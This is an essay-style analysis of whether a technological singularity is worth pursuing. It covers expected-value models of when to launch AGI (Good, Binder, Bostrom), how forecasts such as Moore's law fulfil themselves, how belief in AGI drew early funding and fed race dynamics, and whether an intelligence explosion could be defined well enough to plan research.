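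Yudkowsky also argued that leaving the matter to a later generation would be pointless, because the fundamental options would be the same. But a delay can change the odds without changing the options, just as adding bullets in Russian roulette raises the chance of dying while the two possible outcomes stay the same.

Whether Good's claim is true depends on how the machine's own danger compares with the dangers it would remove. Suppose, for illustration, that launching it now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that another year of safety work would reduce this to 9.5%. Suppose too that a successful launch would remove every other threat to the species. If people launch now, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If they wait, it has a 90.5% chance of surviving the launch, but first it has to get through the year. Waiting is the worse choice only if some other disaster would end humanity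 during that year with a probability above

$$1 - \frac{0.900}{0.905} \approx 0.0055$$

or about 0.55%. At that rate humanity would have roughly a 42% chance of destroying itself within a century. Someone who thinks the other dangers are that great, and expects safety research to progress this slowly, should agree with Good. Someone who thinks they are smaller should wait. If the machine would remove only some of the other dangers, the case for launching now is weaker still.

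*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) argues that waiting should stop when another year would improve the odds of a safe launch only as much as other dangers worsen the odds of reaching it. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and other dangers amount to 0.5% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the machine's risk has fallen to about 5%, since a tenth of 5% is 0.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a larger risk, and he warned that giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer, because a reckless company could use the improvement to launch earlier.

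Good himself apparently changed his mind. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in autobiographical notes from 1998, Good suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### What does a year's delay cost?

A different argument for speed is that people will die in the meantime. Yudkowsky made it in 2000, pointing out that 150,000 people were dying every day. All four of his grandparents were still living, and he wanted them to stay alive.

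A simple example puts a price on the wait. Suppose that a successful singularity would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, and that a failed one would kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so each year of delay costs

$$\frac{60 \text{ million}}{8 \text{ billion}} = 0.75\%$$

of the people now alive. Counting only them, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of losing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. If the year cut the risk by two points, waiting would save about 160 million lives on average and cost 60 million. If it cut the risk by only 0.2 points, it would save about 16 million, and launching at once would be better.

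The example may overstate the urgency of a singularity, because new medicines take time to reach people and some deaths have nothing to do with medicine. If a singularity prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even figure would fall to about 0.38 points. The example also leaves out any improvement in survivors' lives, which would make delay worse, and the other threats to humanity that Good and Binder had in mind. It counts the end of the species as no worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

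The calculation also gives altruists a possible answer to the free-rider problem. If 10,000 researchers together bring a singularity forward by a year, each brings it forward by 53 minutes on average, which by this calculation saves 6,000 lives. Few people in any other job could hope to save as many. But 6,000 is only about one in 1.3 million of the world's 8 billion people. If a researcher's work raises the risk that everyone dies by more than that fraction, it loses more lives than it saves. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so she can't tell from this arithmetic whether she is doing enormous good or harm.

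### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the fullest version of the argument from present deaths. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a needless risk.

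He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If rejuvenation medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Most of this astonishing figure comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making 60 in all, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If life were also twice as good afterwards, it would be 67%.

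The choice between now and never is also unrealistic, because people can launch later. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and calculates the delay that gives people alive today the most years of life. The table shows some of his results.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
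|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research makes slow but useful progress. Waiting gains little if the research makes almost no progress, and rapid progress soon finishes the work. At a 50% risk, removing half of the remaining danger each year, rather than a tenth, shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9. So in this model, someone who wants a safe singularity soon might do more for it by working on safety than by making AI more capable.

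These waits are probably too short, because the model assumes that 2.5% of the population dies each year. That gives the right life expectancy, but people don't die at a constant rate, and the true figure for the next few years is about 0.75%. The model therefore overstates deaths in the early years of a delay more than threefold. Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula, with an initial risk of 20% and a tenth of it removed each year, lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true best wait would be a little shorter, because the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age. With an initial risk of 5%, launching at once is still best under the corrected formula.

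Bostrom also tests other assumptions. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year it lies in the future, the 1,400-year lives are worth much less, and waiting to launch becomes more attractive. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, this discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. People who dislike gambling with their lives should also wait longer. If life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, the best launch date is sooner, although beyond a certain point further improvement hardly changes the answer.

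In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the system is built, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work. Progress slows again once the easiest problems are solved. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to pause for months or a few years at that stage, and in some it is best to speed up the earlier work to reach the pause sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This argument for working towards superintelligence is unusually specific about which part of the work to hurry. It depends on companies pausing once they have built the system, and Bostrom notes that the leader is currently only a few months ahead of its competitors.

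The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait a decade for better odds, while a 90-year-old probably can't. People who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should aim for an earlier date. He rejects the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, which would mean that the young have far more to lose from a failed launch than the old have to gain from a successful one. He argues that many people's reluctance to live much longer may come from the illness and loneliness of old age, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. The young would still bear a risk mainly for other people's benefit, and he doesn't say in the paper who should have the authority to impose it on them.

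Some readers have taken the paper as a call to action. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* (2026) with the conclusion that "we should go for it". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 and might have expected to gain from haste, described it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*). Bostrom is more cautious. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody can simply set the date and a badly designed pause could make matters worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom adds that he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people.

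### People who do not exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. He estimated that for every second humanity delays settling the nearby galaxies, it loses the chance of about a hundred trillion human lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of what they could support, whereas extinction loses all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

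The figure follows if the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. Ten million years are then 1% of the total, and one year is a billionth. A year's delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by only 0.0000001 percentage points, compared with 0.75 points in the example that counted only people now alive.

In practice the threshold must be much higher, because a delay also exposes humanity to other dangers for longer. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending the species each year, a year's delay has to cut the risk from the machine by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is still less than a seventh of 0.75. So counting future people usually favours waiting, unless the other dangers are as great as Good supposed.

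Moral philosophers disagree about whether to count future people, and no model of AI can settle the question. Some leave them out, arguing that a person who never exists has lost nothing. Others point out that most people would condemn a policy that poisoned the world of 2150, even though nobody it would harm has been born. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that Bostrom also planned to analyse timing from the impersonal point of view, which counts future people, but left this for later work that "might never get done".

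Counting future people also changes what believers in an inevitable singularity should do. Hurrying a singularity that is certain to come can only gain time, while working for one that might never come could achieve everything it would bring. People who want a singularity therefore have the most reason to work for its arrival if they think it is *not* inevitable. If they think it is inevitable but could go badly, then by Bostrom's earlier estimate, raising the chance of its going well by one percentage point is worth as much as bringing it about ten million years sooner.

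### Aiming at the benefits instead

In *What Is the Singularity?*, the economist Ted Chu (2014) complains that he has not seen a good argument for focusing our efforts on a singularity. He objects that the concept is neutral, because people learn from it that technology will overwhelm them, and perhaps when, but not why they should want this. "We need a weapon, but a flag is more important", he writes. Chu calls the posthuman future highly desirable and thinks people should make it their mission. He rejects human happiness as the goal because he believes that our species has a transitional part to play in the evolution of the universe.

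Chu's cosmic purpose will persuade few people who don't already share it, but his objection doesn't depend on it. A singularity, meaning very fast or incomprehensible change, could be wonderful or terrible, so anyone who wants one must want it for what it would bring, such as cures, wealth or safety. Its supporters have generally agreed. In its essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which Technology Liberation Front quoted at length, the Singularity Institute based its case on the problems that a greater intelligence could solve and did not appeal to inevitability.

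If people want the benefits of a singularity, they could aim at them directly. A laboratory can set out to cure Alzheimer's disease or make electricity cheaper without trying to build a superintelligence. It can measure its progress, its successes are useful even if no singularity comes, and its failures don't endanger everyone. Chu does not propose this, because he thinks maximising human well-being is the wrong goal.

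The Singularity Institute wrote that asking which problems a superintelligence would solve is like asking Benjamin Franklin to predict electronic circuits from his experiments with electricity. People can set only a lower limit on the benefits, by naming problems that faster human-like thinking would solve. The comparison is partly fair, but Franklin did not need to foresee computers to justify his experiments, and they did not put the whole species at risk. An unspecified benefit is a weaker justification when the danger is that large.

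A stronger reply is that narrow goals may achieve too little. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in rich countries, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else. A machine that could work on every disease at once would avoid this limitation, but so would a treatment for ageing, which researchers can work towards without a superintelligence.

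A treatment that slowed aging would also weaken the argument for haste. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching AGI, when safety research had made the risk very small. Most people now alive could expect to live to see it, and their risk of dying during the wait would be no greater than during a delay of less than ten years at present death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

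## Does believing in it draw effort towards it?

The third premise of the case for a singularity as a goal is that awareness will redirect effort. People often fail to do what they have reason to do, so this premise needs separate evidence about how people behave.

### Predictions that change what happens

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. He meant a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a healthy bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, but the bank has lent most of it out and can't repay everyone at once, so it fails. In 1936 Merton had described the reverse, a prediction that defeats itself. His example was Marx's prediction that wealth would become increasingly concentrated while workers sank into misery. Socialists spread the prediction, workers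 responded by organising trade unions, and the unions slowed the process.

By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling claim must start out false. The claim that a singularity is inevitable would therefore qualify only if nobody would have brought one about without believing it. If someone would have built the necessary machines anyway, the belief could change only when they were built and who built them. If the belief frightened governments into a lasting ban, the claim would be self-defeating.

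Sociologists who study expectations have described how a forecast attracts effort. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that people convert promises into requirements. For example, an engineer says that a device will reach a certain speed in five years, and a funder pays for the work on that basis. The engineer then has to deliver, and a rival who ignores the promise risks ending up with an obsolete product. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, consider such promises especially important before a technology reaches the market, when investors have to pay for something not yet shown to be useful. Nerlich (2017) writes that portraying the future in a certain way prompts investments that "pull those futures into the present".

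Belief in a technology does not always attract enough effort to produce what people expected. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars, observes that early hype about a field often far exceeds what the field eventually produces. Its examples include nanotechnology, the field Yudkowsky was racing against in his plan of 2000.

### How Moore's law became a target

Moore's law is the standard example of a technological forecast that fulfilled itself. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published it in 1965. He wanted to know how many components a chip should have for each component to cost as little as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon, but a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. Moore plotted five points, saw that the cheapest number had doubled every year, and assumed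 ten more doublings from the 64 or so components of the time:

$$64 \times 2^{10} \approx 65{,}000$$

The chip engineer Chris Mack recounts how Moore's prediction turned out in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). In 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded after making the prediction, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, so he was off by only one doubling.

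Historians disagree about how much anyone was trying to meet Moore's forecast in that first decade. Mollick (2006) interviewed Moore, who didn't think anybody was planning a business around it even in 1975. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) presents Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Both accounts can be partly right, because a company can use a forecast to sell its products before anyone else starts to plan by it.

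The trend was also less regular than people came to believe. In 1975 Moore predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years by about 1980, because a new kind of memory chip would leave engineers no wasted space to exploit. Natural background radiation made those chips fail, and the slowdown came almost at once. In 1977 Moore's colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles. Noyce didn't mention that Moore had plotted only chips near the limit of what was possible, which left a gap between 1965 and 1968, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth. Mollick thinks these articles created the law's reputation, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial.

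In his account, competition from Japan then forced companies to keep up with the trend. Memory chips become much cheaper to make as production grows, so the first company to sell a new generation could cut its prices before its rivals had started. For the 64K generation, American companies tried new methods that they could also use for the next one, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their previous design instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Their government had put a quarter of a billion dollars into joint research, and by 1983 they controlled three quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Before this, when a few American companies were late, the whole generation was late. Now any company that fell behind the usual pace lost its customers, and one that tried to move faster with risky inventions could lose them too.

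Chip manufacturers had reason to keep pace with Moore's law whether or not they believed in it. One that had never heard of the law would still have lost out by bringing a chip to market two years after a cheaper rival. By the mid-1980s people in the industry closely identified its pace with the law, but competition may have set that pace, with the law only describing it.

Belief plays a clearer role in the roadmaps the industry drew up from the 1990s, first for the United States and then for the world. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore and his closest associates established them because Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that chip makers had left long-range research to equipment vendors, universities and governments, none of which could see exactly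 what the others were doing. The roadmap gave them a common target. According to its own description in Schubert (2007), *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie*, teams from these organisations then identified the critical problems in reaching that target and encouraged solutions.

Suppose making a smaller transistor requires a new lamp, a new lens and a new light-sensitive coating. A company that finishes the lens two years before the lamp is ready can't sell it yet, and one that finishes two years late has lost its customers. Each supplier does best by aiming for the same date as the others, so a published date can come true mainly because everyone has read it. Van Gerven reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore came to feel his law almost drove the industry instead of just recording its progress.

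A trend can also hold when no one is using it as a target. The Technium, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes an earlier curve that pointed to space flight decades sooner than most enthusiasts expected. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on the curve's schedule in 1957, although its secretive engineers were almost certainly not using the curve to set their dates. Kelly asks whether such curves are self-fulfilling or reveal a trend inherent in technology.

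For chips, physics certainly helped. For decades a smaller transistor was also faster and used less power, so every generation was worth buying. That stopped in the early 2000s, when current began to leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. The industry also expected a new method of printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004, but manufacturers did not use it in mass production until about 2019. The shared target sustained investment in the method through those fifteen years but could not prevent the delay.

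The chip industry's roadmap was effective because chip makers could check within two or three years whether they were on schedule, and could sell every generation along the way. Forecasts of a singularity lack these features. A lens maker can't work out from a date such as 2045 what to deliver next year. If belief in a singularity draws effort towards it, it probably does so by persuading particular people to change what they work on.

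### One reader in a thousand

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky assumed that at least 1,000 people would have to read an article about the singularity, not merely receive the magazine, to produce one who would help in the early stages. He based this rough figure on experience with a website. Readers already comfortable with very advanced technology might respond ten times as well. An article with 50,000 readers would yield 50 recruits, or 500 if the audience was receptive, so even in the better case 99% of readers would do nothing useful for the singularity.

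That is a low estimate from someone who believed strongly in the cause, and it counts against the third premise as a claim about people in general. But his plan needed only a few founders, funders, writers and exceptional programmers. He hoped that a singularity would become the "Silicon Crusade", the favourite charity of every technology millionaire. He had given up on approaching celebrities directly because most had a policy of making contact themselves, so they would have to read an article and become interested.

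Much of his advice was about how to write it. He graded audiences by "shock level", the most advanced technology they could comfortably contemplate, and advised against asking readers to jump more than two levels at once. A first article for newcomers could mention nanotechnology and AI but should leave out godlike machines. It should present the singularity as a moral quest, because people who thought immortality unnatural would not want it as a reward. Writers could omit parts of the story, but readers who later learned the rest should not feel they had been lied to.

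He also expected the idea to create enemies. He wrote that the safest path relied on nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing about the singularity, believing in it or spreading the idea. He thought this was probably impossible, since someone else would spread it if he didn't. So he planned to address the general public only if he had to, and would have preferred to finish before the singularity became a political issue.

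### From the conference to the laboratories

The hope of attracting rich supporters partly came true. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a major donor to the Singularity Institute and backed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis later said that he was hoping to meet Thiel, and that he caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel's investment fund became one of DeepMind's first backers.

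This shows that the singularity circle helped a laboratory aiming at AGI find money when few investors would consider one, but not that it gave the founders their goal, which they already had. Legg is a better example of a forecast changing someone's work. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading a book by Kurzweil. He was persuaded that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. But someone can believe that this growth puts AGI within reach without thinking AGI inevitable.

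The evidence about OpenAI is mostly testimony. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's account is some evidence because he was there when OpenAI began, but he was also needling a critic who had spent years warning against such projects, and he may have exaggerated.

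The evidence for other links is weaker. Fisher and Severini note that Altman, Thiel and Elon Musk, another founder of OpenAI, all endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Their endorsements show that they knew the argument, but not that it changed what they did. In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that Vinge's essay influenced OpenAI through Yudkowsky's followers. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit so that it would not ignore the dangers of AI. Farrell does not document the influence in his short opinion article.

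If Altman and Farrell are right, people responded to a warning about superintelligence by founding a company to build AGI. The founders accepted that AGI was coming and dangerous, and concluded that careful people should be the ones to build it.

### Fear of coming second

Fisher and Severini argue that belief also draws effort through competition. They divide writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, are certain this will happen, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it likely. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, share the transformationalists' interest in long-range trends but expect growth to level off. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

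In their view, the two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how long a stretch of history a forecaster should use, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back. Technical knowledge alone can't settle these questions. A singularity requires innovations to outpace bottlenecks, while a steady state follows if the two keep pace and stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster. Belief in a singularity can speed up innovation by attracting researchers, but belief alone doesn't remove bottlenecks.

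Confidence about these questions is much older than AI. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams formulated a law of acceleration, starting from the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini suspect that similar confidence has entered more cautious work through surveys. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's curves and relied on polls of experts. In the more recent poll, only 31% of those approached answered, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to reply. If a book based on their answers brings more believers into the field, the next poll may show greater confidence even if nobody has learnt anything new about machines.

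The study concludes that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself, because those who hold it feel immense pressure to reach AGI first. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They think recognising how uncertain the forecasts are would give governments and companies more room to choose.

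This is a plausible hypothesis, but the study analyses arguments and does not measure what companies did. Believing that AGI is certain also gives a company a reason to hurry only if it thinks the winner will keep its lead. A company that expects to be able to copy AGI cheaply should let someone else pay for the research.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined that second belief in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race and of one side's victory. Such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to neglect safety and makes rivals less willing to cooperate. It may also start a real race. They recommended that governments and researchers describe AI as a shared project for the common good.

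The stag hunt discussed earlier shows how talk could start a race. With those numbers, each side should build once it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to do so. Suppose both put the chance at 10%, so neither builds. Then speeches about a race raise both estimates to 30%, so both should build. Each side was wrong at first to think the other was likely to build, but acting on that belief made it true, as in Merton's bank run.

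The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Physicists urged the American government to act in 1939 because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German project never came close, and American investigators knew this by the end of 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued anyway. A mistaken belief about a race had helped draw in an enormous effort, although the physicists were right that a bomb was possible.

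### Effort that goes elsewhere

The same beliefs have led people to stop building AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose teams made some of the discoveries behind the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in May 2023 because of his fears about AI's future. That month he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Fisher and Severini report that the UN Secretary-General responded within two weeks with proposals for global governance. MIRI turned from building a superintelligence to opposing one, and others have called for a pause or a ban.

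Effort spent on safety is harder to classify. As Farrell recounts, some of OpenAI's staff left because they feared the company cared more about the opportunities of AI than the dangers. They founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Their concern led to safety research, but also to another company building advanced AI.

Belief in rapid progress can also be a reason to wait. In 1999 a group of astronomers at the University of Arizona, in a half-joking paper on Moore's law and "slacking", asked when a scientist should postpone a long calculation and buy a faster computer later. Suppose that the calculation would take *T* years on today's machine and that speed doubles every 18 months. A scientist who waits *w* years before starting will finish after

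$$w + T \times 2^{-w/1.5}$$

years. Waiting pays whenever *T* is more than about 2.2 years. If the job would take ten years today, the best plan is to do nothing for 3.3 years and then finish in another 2.2, which saves four and a half years.

Someone who expects machines to surpass human researchers soon has a reason to leave hard problems to them, just as someone who expects faster computers has a reason to delay a long calculation. But computers get faster only because chip makers keep working on them. If everyone who believed in a singularity put off AI research until AI could do it for them, their belief would keep the singularity from happening.

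### Did belief bring the money?

Profit and working technology may explain most of the investment in AI, without any belief in a singularity. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, and two years later Goertzel still found the vast majority of AI researchers deeply sceptical of that kind of optimism. Although forecasts of a singularity were already available, the large sums came once programs worked and people wanted to use them. A neural network from Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and Google bought the group's company the next year. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million, after DeepMind had built a program that learnt to play Atari video games. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion more in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

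Belief better explains the small early investments. Thiel backed DeepMind before it had a product, and OpenAI's first donors gave to a non-profit that could not pay them a return. This fits Brown and Michael's view that expectations are crucial when value has yet to be shown. The early money may have mattered far more than its size suggests if it made later demonstrations happen sooner. But Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades without any singularity in mind, so someone would probably have produced similar results soon anyway.

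The timing of investments can't fully show whether investors were drawn by profit or by belief in a singularity, because a successful demonstration encourages both. ChatGPT's success led investors to expect profits from AI and led many of them to believe that AGI was near. Better evidence would come from a slump in which AI companies' revenue collapsed while their investors still expected a singularity. Only those who had come for profit should then leave.

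Researchers could also record what people believe before they apply for jobs at AI laboratories. Asking them after they are hired is less useful, because people tend to adopt the outlook of the place where they work. If applicants who expect a singularity consistently choose a laboratory over a bank more often than other applicants with the same skills and offers, pay cannot explain the difference.

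An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give some students a forecast of a singularity and others an article about AI's commercial prospects, then follow their careers. But if Yudkowsky's guess was right, the study would have to be large. When one reader in 1,000 responds, the chance that none of 100 readers does is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

A study of that size would probably find nothing even if the forecast worked as well as he hoped. A study would need about 3,000 readers to have a 95% chance of finding even one recruit. Even then, it would almost certainly miss the kind of influence Altman described, in which a handful of readers go on to found a laboratory.

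## Can the goal be defined well enough to plan research?

Even if one reader in a thousand joins the effort after reading a forecast of a singularity, those recruits need something to work on. The fourth premise of the case for a singularity as a goal is that people can organise the work as research, which takes more than hoping for a singularity and predicting its date.

### What a programme needs

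The planners of a research programme need a description of the end state, a test that would show they had reached it, a result that everyone would count as failure, sub-problems to start on, and milestones that an outsider can check.

The Apollo programme had all of these. Kennedy's goal was clear enough that even people who distrusted NASA could check whether it had been met. The Jodrell Bank observatory in England tracked the landing craft on its way down in July 1969, and astronomers have since bounced lasers off a reflector that the crew left behind. Engineers could start at once on sub-problems such as docking. The milestones also revealed delays. NASA's first six Ranger missions failed, and the seventh sent back close-up pictures of the Moon only in July 1964. NASA would have missed Kennedy's goal if it had not landed a crew by the end of 1969, whatever else it had learnt.

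A programme can meet milestones and still miss its aim, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. Its engineers measured reasoning by speed, aiming for 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is a single step of an argument. By 1992 their machines had passed the lower figure. But the machines could not converse as planned, few companies wanted them, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

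Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, identified a weakness in the approach while the project was still young. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes the project as an attempt to put many expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's conscious reasoning, into one very fast computer. Solomonoff wrote that the approach would have serious limitations if unconscious thought works differently from conscious thought. The engineers had chosen a milestone they knew how to reach, but they had no good evidence that reaching it would bring them closer to a machine that understood people.

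A missed milestone isn't enough reason to stop a programme, since Apollo missed several and still reached the Moon. In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a programme by what its members do after a failure. They usually protect their central assumptions and adjust less important ones. Lakatos called a programme "progressive" if the adjusted theory predicts new facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it "degenerating" if the adjustments only explain away past failures.

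Lakatos's example of a progressive programme was Newton's physics, which Edmond Halley used to predict correctly that a comet would return around the end of 1758. He considered Marxism degenerating because its followers had expected revolution first in the most industrialised countries and explained afterwards why it had come in Russia. Lakatos allowed people to stay in a degenerating programme if they were honest about its record. By his standard, Goertzel's promise of a singularity ten years after the money arrives is a poor start, because nothing that happens before the ten years are up can count against it.

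### Which singularity could anyone specify?

Defining the singularity as a limit to prediction does not give researchers a specification to work toward, because nobody can describe what lies beyond that limit. It also gives them no way to test whether the singularity has arrived. Forecasts often fail for ordinary reasons, so a run of bad ones would not show that superhuman minds were responsible.

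Someone who used incomprehensibility as the test for a singularity could not tell a superintelligence from a broken computer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines people watching a society of software minds from outside. At first they could record what the minds were doing and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later they could measure only coarse statistics. A society that used its memory efficiently would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise.

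Accelerating change has the opposite problem of offering too many end states. Eden lists several quantities that writers have said are accelerating: computing speed per dollar, economic growth, the output of goods and services, and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. These need not rise together. A steady exponential curve also has no natural end point, because a quantity that doubles every two years does so everywhere on the curve.

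A planner could pick a threshold for economic growth. Hutter reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought that superhuman machines might cut this to a month or even a week. "The world economy doubles within a month" is a clear end state that statisticians could test. But growth that fast would depend on mines, ports, power stations and laws as well as on machines. If it didn't happen, no laboratory could tell whether its own work was at fault.

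An intelligence explosion comes closest to a usable goal because it starts with a machine that someone could build and examine. Planners still need a way to measure the machine's intelligence. Hutter points out that Chalmers's argument avoids defining intelligence, and he prefers a formal definition that he developed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

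Here *π* is the system, *μ* is any environment that a computer could simulate, and *V* is the system's expected reward there. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one whose program is ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much.

The definition is exact, but no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, add that even with an agreed formula, researchers would not know where the human level is. People have broad abilities but are much better suited to the kinds of environment in which human intelligence develops, and nobody has described those environments mathematically.

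A planner can define the goal by how well an AI system performs at one job, AI research. Suppose an AI system and a team of human experts each receive the same model, the same computing budget and a month to improve it. Independent judges then compare the results on tests that neither side has seen. If the AI wins, its improved model takes the same assignment, and the cycle repeats. If each generation wins by more than the last, outsiders have good evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. If the gains shrink for five generations in a row, the attempt has failed.

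The numbers here are arbitrary, and how large the gains must be to keep growth accelerating is a separate question. But the example has every feature that Apollo had. It covers only the beginning of an explosion. Hutter expects outside observers to notice rising intelligence up to a point but never to witness the final stages, so a goal that outsiders can check has to fall early in the explosion. Reaching that goal would not guarantee that human affairs changed beyond recognition, which is what most people mean by a singularity.

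### Milestones since 1985

Solomonoff had already set out seven milestones, labelled A to G. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that launched AI as a field. The other six had not yet been reached.

| Milestone | What it requires | Solomonoff's estimate | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative work | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 | No agreed theory |
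| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | Reached on a loose reading |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store most of it in a useful form | 5 to 10 years after B | Largely reached |
| E | Problem solving near the human level in chosen fields | A few years after C and D | Reached for much of mathematics, disputed elsewhere |
| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | Not shown |
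| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | Not reached |

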